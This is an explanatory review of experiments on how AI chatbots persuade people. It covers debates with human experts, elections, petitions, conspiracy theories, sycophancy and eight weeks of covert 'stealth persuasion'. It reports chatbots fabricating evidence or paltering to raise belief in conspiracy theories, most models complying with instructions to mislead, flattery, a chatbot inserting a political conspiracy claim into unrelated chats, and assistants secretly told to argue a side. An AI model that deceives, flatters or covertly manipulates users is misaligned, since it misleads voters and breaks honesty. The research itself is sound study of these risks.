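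Coaching helped the debaters very little. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which could be chance. When the researchers estimated the AI's effect separately for each experiment, its lead over the debaters fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after.

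Limiting the AI to roughly human message length and speed made much more difference. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, exactly matching that of the coached debaters. The margin of error was about 1.7 points either way. The debaters had averaged 54 words a message and taken about 95 seconds to write each one, while the unrestricted AI had averaged 294 words and replied in under a second.

The experiment tested persuasion between strangers who typed to each other. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep people from using AI-written text. This also kept the human participants from pasting prepared answers, as a campaign volunteer might. The results don't show how an AI would compare with a friend or a canvasser at the door.

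### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with the advertisements that campaigns already buy, in two experiments with 19,145 Americans. The main measure was the share of people who supported the chatbot's side afterwards, so the percentage points it reports are not the same as points on an opinion scale.

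Chatbots raised support for letting immigrants in the country illegally pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds. They raised opposition to a $15 minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with about 5.9 for an advertisement. The minimum wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault left the video blank, so the researchers adapted the advertisement's figure from an earlier study. People also spent much longer with the chatbots, which typically wrote over 600 words in a conversation of seven turns. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot conversation persuades people more than an advertisement does, but not that it persuades them more per minute.

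In the second experiment, in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect (18.7 points), followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). The order was the same on both issues. On the minimum wage, where the estimates were most precise, the gap between Claude and Grok was statistically significant, but the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between families of models, but it had only three to five results for each family, all from older models.

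Even Grok 4, which did badly at xAI's codeword game, persuaded more than one in ten people to switch sides on a real political question.

All four models had larger effects when they argued for the liberal position than for the conservative one. Chen and colleagues can't say why, because each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view, so the liberal and conservative arguments went to different people. The models may be better at liberal arguments, or the opponents of these two policies may have been easier to persuade.

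### Voters and candidates

People may hold firmer views about a presidential candidate than about college tuition. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots on real elections. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes the American experiment, in which the researchers randomly assigned more than 2,000 people to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. In conversations of about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale.

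The effects were larger in the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that in many cases the chatbots moved opposition voters by 10 points or more. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, said that about one person in ten in those countries changed their voting intention, compared with one in 25 in the United States (News Central TV, *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*). One likely reason is that Americans already knew a lot about both candidates. Earlier research on human campaigning found that voters are easier to persuade about candidates they know less about.

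Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so these chatbots were more like the openly partisan campaigner for a congestion charge than the guide that calls itself neutral. Evidently, people could still be persuaded despite knowing this.

### Does information do the work?

The evidence that chatbots persuade by supplying information comes mainly from 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, who used GPT-4o to count the checkable factual claims in each conversation, which they call its *information density*. The newer version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and evidence, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the persuasion strategies, each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.3 points of persuasion. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect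 across all the chatbot versions tested, and for 75% among commercial models.

The researchers assigned the strategies at random, so they can show that the instruction to use facts and evidence made their chatbots more persuasive. But the link between persuasiveness and the number of claims is only a correlation. An instruction to use facts might also make a chatbot wordier or more confident, and either could be what persuades people. The researchers also compared only eight strategies, and their estimate of the correlation is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.99.

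The 2026 contest with human experts comes closer to testing the cause directly. Limiting the AI to human speed and length cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12 and made it less persuasive. As the theory predicts, participants' ratings of the strength of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, nearly twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood. But the limits also shortened the messages and made people wait for them, which could have reduced persuasion too. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. This is some evidence that shorter messages alone don't explain the drop, but it is again a correlation.

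The theory can explain why coaching failed. The debaters added only about 1.6 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that would have gained them half a point, too little for the experiment to detect. The theory doesn't explain as well why the coached debaters then tied with the slowed-down AI. The paper's figures imply that the debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, while the AI made about 12, so if only the number of claims mattered, the AI should still have won.

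Two other experiments changed the information directly, and their results conflict. Lin and colleagues forbade some of their chatbots to use facts and evidence, which made them less persuasive. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban may make a chatbot worse at conversation generally, so the missing facts may not explain the loss. They instead gave their models an instruction to use information, copied exactly from Hackenburg and colleagues in their first experiment, and found no overall benefit. The instruction seemed to help Claude and Grok a little, but GPT-4.1's persuasive effect fell from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7, and GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0.

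This is the strongest evidence against a general rule that more information makes chatbots more persuasive, because Chen and colleagues also assigned the instruction at random. The instruction did lead the models to cite more sources and numbers, so GPT-5 became less persuasive while offering more evidence. In a further analysis, conversations with more sources and numbers produced no larger shifts in opinion, while those in which the chatbot suggested an action, such as calling a state representative, produced much larger ones. This analysis is weaker evidence, because a chatbot may well suggest actions only to people who are already changing their minds.

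Even where more claims do persuade people, it isn't clear why. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possibilities:

- each claim adds a little to the case;
- a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener;
- people take the sheer number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

They can't tell from their data which is right. The answer affects whether this kind of persuasion counts as manipulation. In the first two cases, people are responding to reasons, which looks like rational persuasion if the claims are true. In the third, the chatbot is exploiting a mental shortcut, which is one mark of manipulation under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition.

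Some evidence suggests that the number of claims persuades people more than their content does. Across the human and AI groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants felt that the partner had lied or made things up. But the content of a false claim can still persuade someone who believes it, and that person may be reasoning sensibly from it. A better test would hold the number of claims constant and vary their relevance. If 20 trivial facts changed people's views as much as 20 important ones, number would be the likelier explanation.

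### Persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments also checked whether the claims were true. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 466,769 of them from 0 to 100, and 81% scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. The changes that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate:

| Model and change | Accurate claims before | Accurate claims after |
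|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025), told to use facts and evidence | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, told to use facts and evidence (second experiment) | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, told to use facts and evidence (third experiment) | 82% | 72% |

The newer release of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one but about 12.5 percentage points less accurate. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. In the 500 conversations with the most persuasive combinations of features, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

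The falsehoods themselves don't seem to persuade people more than facts do. When the researchers told one version of Llama to use made-up information, it was no more persuasive than the version told to use facts. This test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But they also found that, for a given number of claims, having more inaccurate ones wasn't associated with greater persuasion. Rand, who also worked on this study, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". A more likely explanation for the falsehoods is that a chatbot pushed to make more claims runs short of good ones.

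The loss of accuracy may not be inevitable. Fine-tuning on successful conversations made the open models 4.9 percentage points more accurate without making them less persuasive. In the 2026 contest, some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

The accuracy figures depend on an AI fact-checker. Its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages, but all of those messages came from the August 2024 GPT-4o. Nobody has checked the accuracy of its ratings for the newer models, where the drop in accuracy was largest.

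Chatbots' errors can also favour one side. Commenting on the election experiments, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warned that chatbots can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful", according to Nature Asia. They attribute this to imbalances in the information encoded in the models.

### Does personal data help?

People worried about personalised political messages well before chatbots could write them, especially after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) point out that campaigns were limited by the work of profiling people and writing a message for each one, and by their inability to hold a dialogue with them. Language models could remove both obstacles.

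Experiments differ on how much personalisation increases persuasion. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), an early and much-cited paper, used models from the GPT-3 generation. Hackenburg and colleagues list it among the studies that stress how powerful, and therefore dangerous, personalisation could be. Argyle and colleagues found that personalised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

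Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 result falls between the two, though much closer to the second. They tried three methods of personalisation. In the simplest, they gave the chatbot the user's initial opinion and reasons for it. In the other two, they trained either the chatbot or its reward model on this information and nine more facts about the user, such as age, gender and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point. The average gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.64.

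The size of Argyle and colleagues' sample helps to explain the disagreement. An experiment with 500 people in each group has a margin of error of about three points, so it would almost always miss a gain of half a point. Their result is therefore compatible with a small benefit. A large benefit is harder to reconcile with Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 result, at least for the kinds of data they used. Personalisation can help much only if different people respond very differently to the same argument, and in these experiments they apparently didn't.

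Using personal data to tailor arguments may still matter, for two reasons. Any chatbot already adapts to what its user says, so these experiments measured only what a file of personal data adds to an ordinary conversation. The disguised guide to the congestion charge didn't need a file, because the resident could mention her son's asthma herself. None of the nine facts was as intimate as a child's illness. A campaign might also use personal data to decide whom to approach and what to ask of them, which may matter more than how it words the argument.

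### From opinions to actions

Changing someone's opinion matters more if they then act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to consider signing one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. People counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

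A conversation with a persuasive chatbot raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat on a neutral topic. In the first experiment it also raised donations to the organisation by about 8p per person. These are small actions, and participants were paid to take the survey. Still, giving a campaign your email address has a small but real downside, so politeness to the researchers seems less likely to explain signing than to explain a change on an opinion scale.

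The chatbots that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither differed significantly from zero. Telling the chatbot to provide information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points. The best strategy for getting signatures, which let the chatbot mix all the others, raised signing by 23.7 points.

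Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuading people and mobilising them are different tasks. The chatbots changed opinions mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, and increased signing mostly among those who did. This makes sense because supporters have little room to change their opinions but may not have signed anything yet. The lack of correlation between a strategy's effect on opinions and its effect on signing is less certain. There were only eight strategies, all with fairly similar effects on signing, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The finding still weakens the case for information as a general explanation of chatbots' influence, since telling a chatbot to provide information seems to change opinions the most but increase action the least.

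In one part of the 2026 contest with human experts, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 fundraisers to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. The AI had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve. It raised the average donation by about 21p compared with a neutral chat, while the fundraisers raised it by about 7p. There is little doubt that the AI did better, but the threefold difference is only approximate because the fundraisers' figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p.

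### How long the effects last

In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. In Lin and colleagues' American election experiment, about a third of the effect remained after a month, according to News Central TV.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 people who had talked to the AI or to human experts five to ten months earlier rate their opinions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human experts' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. Only the AI's remaining effect was statistically significant. Participants in the fundraising test also received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on how much of it participants gave away.

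Hackenburg and colleagues argue that people who had only told the researchers what they wanted to hear would be unlikely to keep doing so for months. This is a fair reason to think the 1.9 points that lasted were real changes of mind, but a weaker one for the 11 points that didn't last. Those may have been real changes that wore off, or may have been partly politeness. Politeness is less likely to explain the AI's lead over the humans, because participants didn't know which they were talking to.

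The rate of decay makes timing important for a campaign. A conversation on the eve of a vote could have most of its effect, while one held the previous spring would have very little. The decay also makes it hard to predict from a single conversation how much an assistant would persuade people who use it every day. Hackenburg and colleagues don't yet know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

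## Do conversations with AI leave people better or worse informed?

People who use an ordinary chatbot to research a political issue seem to learn about as much as they would from a web search. But a chatbot instructed to mislead can convince people of a false claim about as easily as one told to debunk it can talk them out of it. Whether AI leaves the public better informed therefore depends on whether chatbots argue for true or false claims, and on what people would have consulted instead.

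Whether a chatbot leaves people better informed depends on the accuracy of its claims as well as its power to persuade. Suppose it can shift people's confidence in a claim by eight points. That shift brings the resident closer to the truth if she wrongly thinks the congestion charge will be £5 and the chatbot argues for the correct £12, but takes her further from it if she has the right figure and the chatbot argues for £5. Researchers can't distinguish these cases in most persuasion experiments because they measure opinions, such as support for the charge, which are neither correct nor incorrect. To measure accuracy, they need claims that are true or false, and some have used conspiracy theories.

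### Conspiracy theories in both directions

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had GPT-4 Turbo talk to 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory and tailor its evidence to each person. Influential theories hold that such beliefs resist evidence because they serve psychological needs, but the researchers suspected that earlier corrections had been too weak and too general. Belief fell by about 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later. The 20% is a relative fall in strength of belief, equivalent to going from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, and not the share of believers who gave up the theory.

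This effect faded more slowly than that of political persuasion, which shrinks by over half within a month. One possible reason is that people who hear one side of a policy debate soon hear the other, while people who learn that a piece of evidence is bogus may never hear a good rebuttal. The experiments also differ in other ways, so the comparison is loose.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether the same kind of conversation can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. They ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and qualified only if they rated their confidence in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers randomly assigned participants to an AI that argued either for or against the theory. Starting with uncertain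 people meant that belief could rise or fall, and avoided comparing believers with sceptics, who differ in many other ways.

In three of the four experiments, the instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence whichever side it argued. An automated check rated 91% of the participants' theories as false and 2% as true, so a stronger belief was nearly always a less accurate one. The table shows the average change in belief, in points, and the share of the AI's supporting claims that the same check rated false.

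| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

When it wasn't instructed to be truthful, GPT-4o was about equally persuasive whether it argued for or against a claim. One participant's confidence that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the standard GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence for it.

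The experiments had no control group, so these figures are changes from before the conversation to after it. The lack of a control group is less of a problem than it might be, because earlier experiments of this type found almost no change among people who chatted with the AI about a different topic.

The truth had one advantage that the averages don't show, which is that debunking produced large changes in belief more often. In the first experiment, 16% of the people whose AI argued against the theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those whose AI argued for it. The misleading AI led many people to think the theory might have some merit, while the debunking AI led a smaller number to largely abandon it. The same pattern appeared in the fourth experiment, which used newer models.

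Participants in the first two experiments said the misleading AI made stronger arguments than the debunking AI and told them more that they hadn't heard before. This may not hold for all models, since the debunking AI received higher ratings in the paper's pooled analysis of the four experiments.

The debunking half of the 2026 experiments repeated the 2024 finding that evidence can change beliefs that many psychologists thought it couldn't. But the newer results undermine the inference that AI persuasion naturally favours the truth. In 2024 the model argued for accurate beliefs because the researchers had told it to. Neither paper shows which side a chatbot takes when it hasn't been assigned one.

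### How far safeguards help

The safeguards in the standard GPT-4o made little difference. When instructed to promote the conspiracy theory, it tried to do so in 97% of conversations, the same rate as the version whose safeguards the researchers had removed through further training.

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o always to use accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. This cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and left its ability to debunk them roughly intact. Part of the drop came from the 15% of conversations in which the model no longer argued for the theory. In these conversations, it often started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and participants' belief fell by 14 points.

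In the other 85%, the model argued for the theory and made few false claims, yet its effect was still 64% as large as the standard version's. The researchers call its method *paltering*, which means using true statements to create a false impression. In the earlier experiments, the unconstrained versions of GPT-4o also raised belief by about 11 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims.

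Claude's results also suggest that these conversations don't depend on lying to persuade people. Claude's share of false claims was less than half of Gemini's or Grok's, yet Claude raised belief at least as much as either. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this fits the finding from the political experiments that false claims are no more persuasive than true ones.

Telling a model to be truthful is a weak safeguard against anyone who writes its instructions, because they can leave that one out. Costello and colleagues present it only as a proof of concept. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 offers better evidence that safeguards can work, because it resisted without any such instruction. When told to promote a theory, it complied in only 21% of conversations and argued against the theory in most of the rest. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. Claude, Gemini and Grok complied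 in 88% to 97% of conversations under the same instructions, so more capable models evidently don't resist automatically. The resistance also might not survive if someone retrained the model, as the researchers did with GPT-4o.

### Corrections and sharing

After each misleading conversation, the researchers told participants that the AI had probably given them false claims, and a second AI rebutted those claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving participants 5.8 points less convinced than when they arrived. The person whose belief about aircraft trails had reached 99% finished at 10%. In the fourth experiment, people who had talked to a debunking AI also had a corrective conversation, and the debunking effect survived it, so the correction did not just teach people to distrust whatever they had heard last.

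These corrections, however, came within minutes, from an AI that had the full transcript, and with an official admission that the first AI might have been lying. A voter misled by a disguised campaign guide would have none of these advantages. The researchers also took all their measurements in a single session. The false beliefs might have faded on their own within weeks, and so might the effect of the corrections.

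In the fourth experiment, people wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. Among those whose AI argued against the theory, the proportion who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22.2. The misleading AIs had much less influence on posting. Claude and Grok raised the proportion who would post in favour by 8.8 and 8.5 points, just short of statistical significance. Gemini's increase of 4 points could easily be due to chance.

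The experiment could have missed a modest effect of misleading conversations on sharing, because with four models and two directions, each of these figures comes from only about 160 people. Two models had almost identical increases, which look more like a small effect than none. But in conversations where the AI followed its instructions, debunking shifted posting about three times as much as promoting the theory did.

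Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing falsehoods can damage their reputation. If so, false beliefs picked up from a chatbot may spread less readily than corrections do, though people can still vote on false beliefs they keep private. The posts were imaginary, but the researchers cite evidence that what people say they would share is a fair guide to what they actually share.

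### Looking up political facts

In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied people using chatbots to look things up, which is more common than using a chatbot instructed to deceive. In the four days after the UK general election of July 2024, they surveyed 2,499 adults who had been eligible to vote. Of those who used chatbots, 32% said they had used one to research current affairs or political issues before the election, equivalent to 13% of all eligible voters. In a separate question about sources of political information, the figure for chatbots was lower, at 9%, compared with 54% for television.

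The researchers then ran randomised trials with 2,858 people. In the main trial, 1,147 participants rated their agreement with true and false statements on climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They researched two of these topics, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine, and then rated the statements again. The two topics they hadn't researched served as a control.

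Researching a topic increased people's belief in the true statements and reduced their belief in the false ones, by similar amounts whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. In the statistical model, research widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26. Using a chatbot rather than a search engine widened it by a further 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes, compared with about 20 for search engine users.

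Showing that two tools are equivalent normally requires an interval that fits inside the range defined in advance as negligible, which here was −0.05 to 0.05. Luettgau and colleagues treat this result as evidence of equivalence because the interval covers that whole range, but it also extends well beyond it. Chatbots could have been better than search by as much as half the total gain, or worse by about a third of it. The trial rules out a collapse in knowledge among chatbot users, but not a moderate difference in either direction.

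A further trial with 1,711 people compared the standard GPT-4o with versions told to be persuasive or sycophantic. Neither instruction made a detectable difference to what people believed. This seems to conflict with the large effects found in other persuasion experiments, but the trial's design may explain much of the difference. The persuasive version argued for a side chosen at random, so its pushes towards the truth and away from it could have cancelled out. Similarly, the sycophantic version backed whatever the user already thought, which could make well-informed people more accurate and misinformed people less so. The researchers also checked whether people switched sides on an issue, but a chatbot that agrees with its users would give them no reason to switch.

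*Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a summary from UK AISI, the government institute where most of the researchers work, concludes that concerns about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated". It acknowledges that the trials covered one country, one election and a handful of models in short sessions. The trials also measured whether people learned the facts they were looking up, not whether they became better at judging new claims without help.

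### When the answer is wrong

Chatbots did less well in a medical trial reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 1,298 UK participants ten medical scenarios and asked them to identify the underlying condition and decide what to do about it. Language models score almost perfectly on medical licensing exams, yet the researchers concluded that people were better off with an online search or their own judgement. The task may explain the difference from the political trial. Someone checking a statement about immigration can more or less paste it into the chatbot, while someone with symptoms has to work out which ones to mention and then make sense of inconsistent answers.

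Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how wrong AI advice affects the people who receive it. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they chose difficult questions that the AI would get wrong and let participants decline to answer. With AI advice available, hardly anyone declined. Participants were right about a third as often as people without the AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. This happened even when the advice appeared without anyone asking for it. Paying people for correct answers and penalising wrong ones made them more careful, but they were still much less willing to decline than people who had no AI.

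The researchers chose questions that chatbots answered wrongly, so these experiments measure how an error affects people, not how often errors occur. The results are therefore compatible with the UK trial, in which the chatbots were evidently right often enough to inform people overall. But they are a reason to worry about the minority of questions that chatbots get wrong, because a person who would otherwise have had no opinion on the congestion charge may end up with a confident and mistaken one.

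Yazan (2026) reports that users relied on a chatbot even when they could check its answers with web search. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, not on the answer itself. A warm conversational style made users more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong. Users who consulted another AI source tended to be more accurate, while those who used traditional web search did not. However, people who seek a second opinion may differ from others in ways that also affect their accuracy.

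### Sycophancy and the choice of comparison

A 2026 study in *Science* concluded that AI sycophancy is widespread and harmful. The chatbots it tested affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In its experiments, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic AI or a non-sycophantic one. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI were afterwards more convinced that they were in the right and less inclined to apologise.

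Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, objects that this shows harm only in comparison with the other AI. People who don't discuss a quarrel with a chatbot will often discuss it with a spouse or friend, who may be just as quick to side with them. The humans in the 49% comparison were mostly advice columnists and strangers on the discussion site Reddit, rather than friends. In one experiment, the non-sycophantic AI also had instructions to regard the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Tappin, who has worked on some of the main chatbot persuasion experiments, accepts that the study was well designed to measure the effect of more versus less sycophancy, but he objects to people reading it as a measure of chatbots' effect on society.

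A developer deciding how to train a model is choosing between more and less sycophancy, so for that decision the right comparison is between one AI and another. If a less flattering version would leave users with a fairer view of their quarrels, the fact that their friends flatter them too doesn't justify the flattering one. However, developers are unlikely to release a model that condemns every user. The most helpful comparison would be between today's chatbots and a realistic, more candid alternative, and the difference there is probably smaller than the difference between a model that flatters users and one that always condemns them.

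Tappin's objection seems right about the effect on society, and research on public knowledge shows how much the choice of comparison matters. In a US study that Tappin describes, people who used ChatGPT to explore crime rates and vaccine safety ended up with more accurate views than people who did no research, but no more accurate than people who searched the web. The UK results show the same pattern. Chatbots have done better than scientific information written by experts in some experiments and worse in others. An early version of ChatGPT wrote less effective fact-checks than human researchers did. Most of these studies used models that are now well out of date, so the ranking may have changed.

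In another example from the UK trial, researching a topic moved participants towards progressive views by almost exactly the same amount whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. If the trial had compared chatbot users only with people who did no research, the shift might have looked like the effect of a left-leaning chatbot.

The EU's AI Act has the same problem. It bans manipulation only if it leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and Tappin points out that neither the Act nor its guidelines seem to specify what "otherwise" means. For example, the disguised voter guide might have changed the resident's vote compared with no chatbot, but not compared with the campaign's usual leaflets.

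*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers state the population, the outcome, the period and what the AI was compared with for every claim they make from a trial. Finding out what chatbots replace in practice is harder. Web traffic can show that people click through to fewer sites when an AI summary appears, but not that they have stopped asking a well-informed colleague. Tappin suggests borrowing methods from research on social media, such as time-use diaries and experiments in which people stop using AI for a while. Even good answers may not stay true for long, because the alternatives change as more people use AI. The colleague, for example, may now be getting her information from a chatbot too.

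## Can a chatbot shift political views in everyday use?

A chatbot can probably shift political views in everyday use, but present evidence suggests not by much. In the most realistic test so far, a chatbot that slipped arguments into people's ordinary conversations for eight weeks moved their views about a tenth as far as one openly persuasive conversation did. It seldom had a chance to bring up the subject, and when it did, a sentence or two persuaded people far less than a full argument. These chances become more common as an election approaches. Questions about elections and voting rose from about one in 200 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 to more than one in 20 on Election Day.

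### Eight weeks of quiet argument

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, where users could hardly miss them. A company that wanted to sway its users more discreetly could have its chatbot bring up a cause only when the conversation was already close to it. This is *stealth persuasion*, which means trying to persuade users during conversations about other matters without telling them.

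Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested it on American voters. They built their own assistant, with the web search and voice features of the big commercial products, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. For the first four weeks participants used the assistant for small paid tasks, such as planning a trip, so that they would get used to it before any persuasion began. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for the next eight weeks:

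- 1,422 people had a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone;
- 1,106 people had the same chatbot without those instructions;
- 632 people also had the ordinary chatbot, but finished with one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view of the policy.

The secret instructions allowed the chatbot to raise basic income at most once in a conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally, such as when someone asked about jobs, taxes or automation. The researchers chose this policy to give the chatbot a good chance of shifting opinions, since few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to everyday questions about money and work.

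The researchers expected the chatbot to bring up basic income with nearly everyone in the stealth group, but after five weeks it had done so with only a third. They then gave all three groups an economics story in their daily news digest and a list of suggested questions about the economy, and by the end the share had reached 60%. They estimate that this would have taken another 11 weeks at the earlier pace. Even with the extra features, the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations.

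| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Median words on basic income per conversation | 54 | 212 |
| Rise in users' sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (SD) | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| Rise in users' sense that it was biased (SD) | 0.12 | 1.28 |

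The stealth effect of 0.034 SD is at the edge of what the experiment could detect. It passed the preregistered test, which checked only for movement towards the chatbot's side, but its 95% interval runs from zero to 0.069. None of the seven weekly surveys along the way detected an effect, and the one-point shift in support could easily be chance. The true effect may be anywhere from zero to about twice the estimate, but the gap between stealth and overt persuasion is not in doubt.

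### Why rarity is only part of the explanation

The average effect might be low only because 40% of the stealth group never encountered the topic of basic income. One way to check is to divide the average effect by the rise in exposure, which estimates the complier average causal effect.

Among people who answered the final survey, being in the stealth group raised the share who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. (The 60% is higher because it counts any mention of basic income.) If the instructions made no difference to the people they never reached, the effect on those they did reach was:

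0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

This estimate of 0.07 SD is still only about a fifth of the 0.36 SD from one overt conversation. It is uncertain, but even the top of its 95% interval, 0.14, is well below 0.36. If the stealth conversations had been as persuasive as the overt one, the whole group would have shifted by 0.51 × 0.36 ≈ 0.18 SD, about five times the observed shift. Limited reach therefore cuts the effect roughly in half, and something else removes about four-fifths of what remains.

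The most likely explanation is that the assistant wrote too little about basic income. The overt chatbot discussed only that topic and wrote about four times as many words on it, which fits the evidence that chatbots persuade people partly by supplying a lot of information. The models were capable enough, since in a separate survey experiment each of the two that ran the assistant shifted opinions on basic income by more than half a standard deviation in one conversation.

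Secrecy doesn't seem to have been the obstacle either, since a chatbot with a hidden agenda did shift opinions when the conversation was about the subject itself. In a pilot on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to argue that social media is good for mental health, without revealing that it was doing so. Opinions shifted by 0.17 SD compared with those of people whose chatbot gave a balanced account. About 0.10 SD remained after three weeks, and no effect was detectable after nine.

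Timing accounts for some of the gap. The researchers measured the overt effect minutes after the conversation, whereas someone in the stealth group might have last seen basic income mentioned in August and answered the final survey at the end of September. About a quarter of respondents had a conversation that offered an opening within 24 hours of that survey. For them, the estimated effect on people reached was 0.14 SD, or two-fifths of the overt effect. This figure is only suggestive, because people's own choice of topics determined who was in this group. It is consistent with other experiments, in which chatbot persuasion faded quickly.

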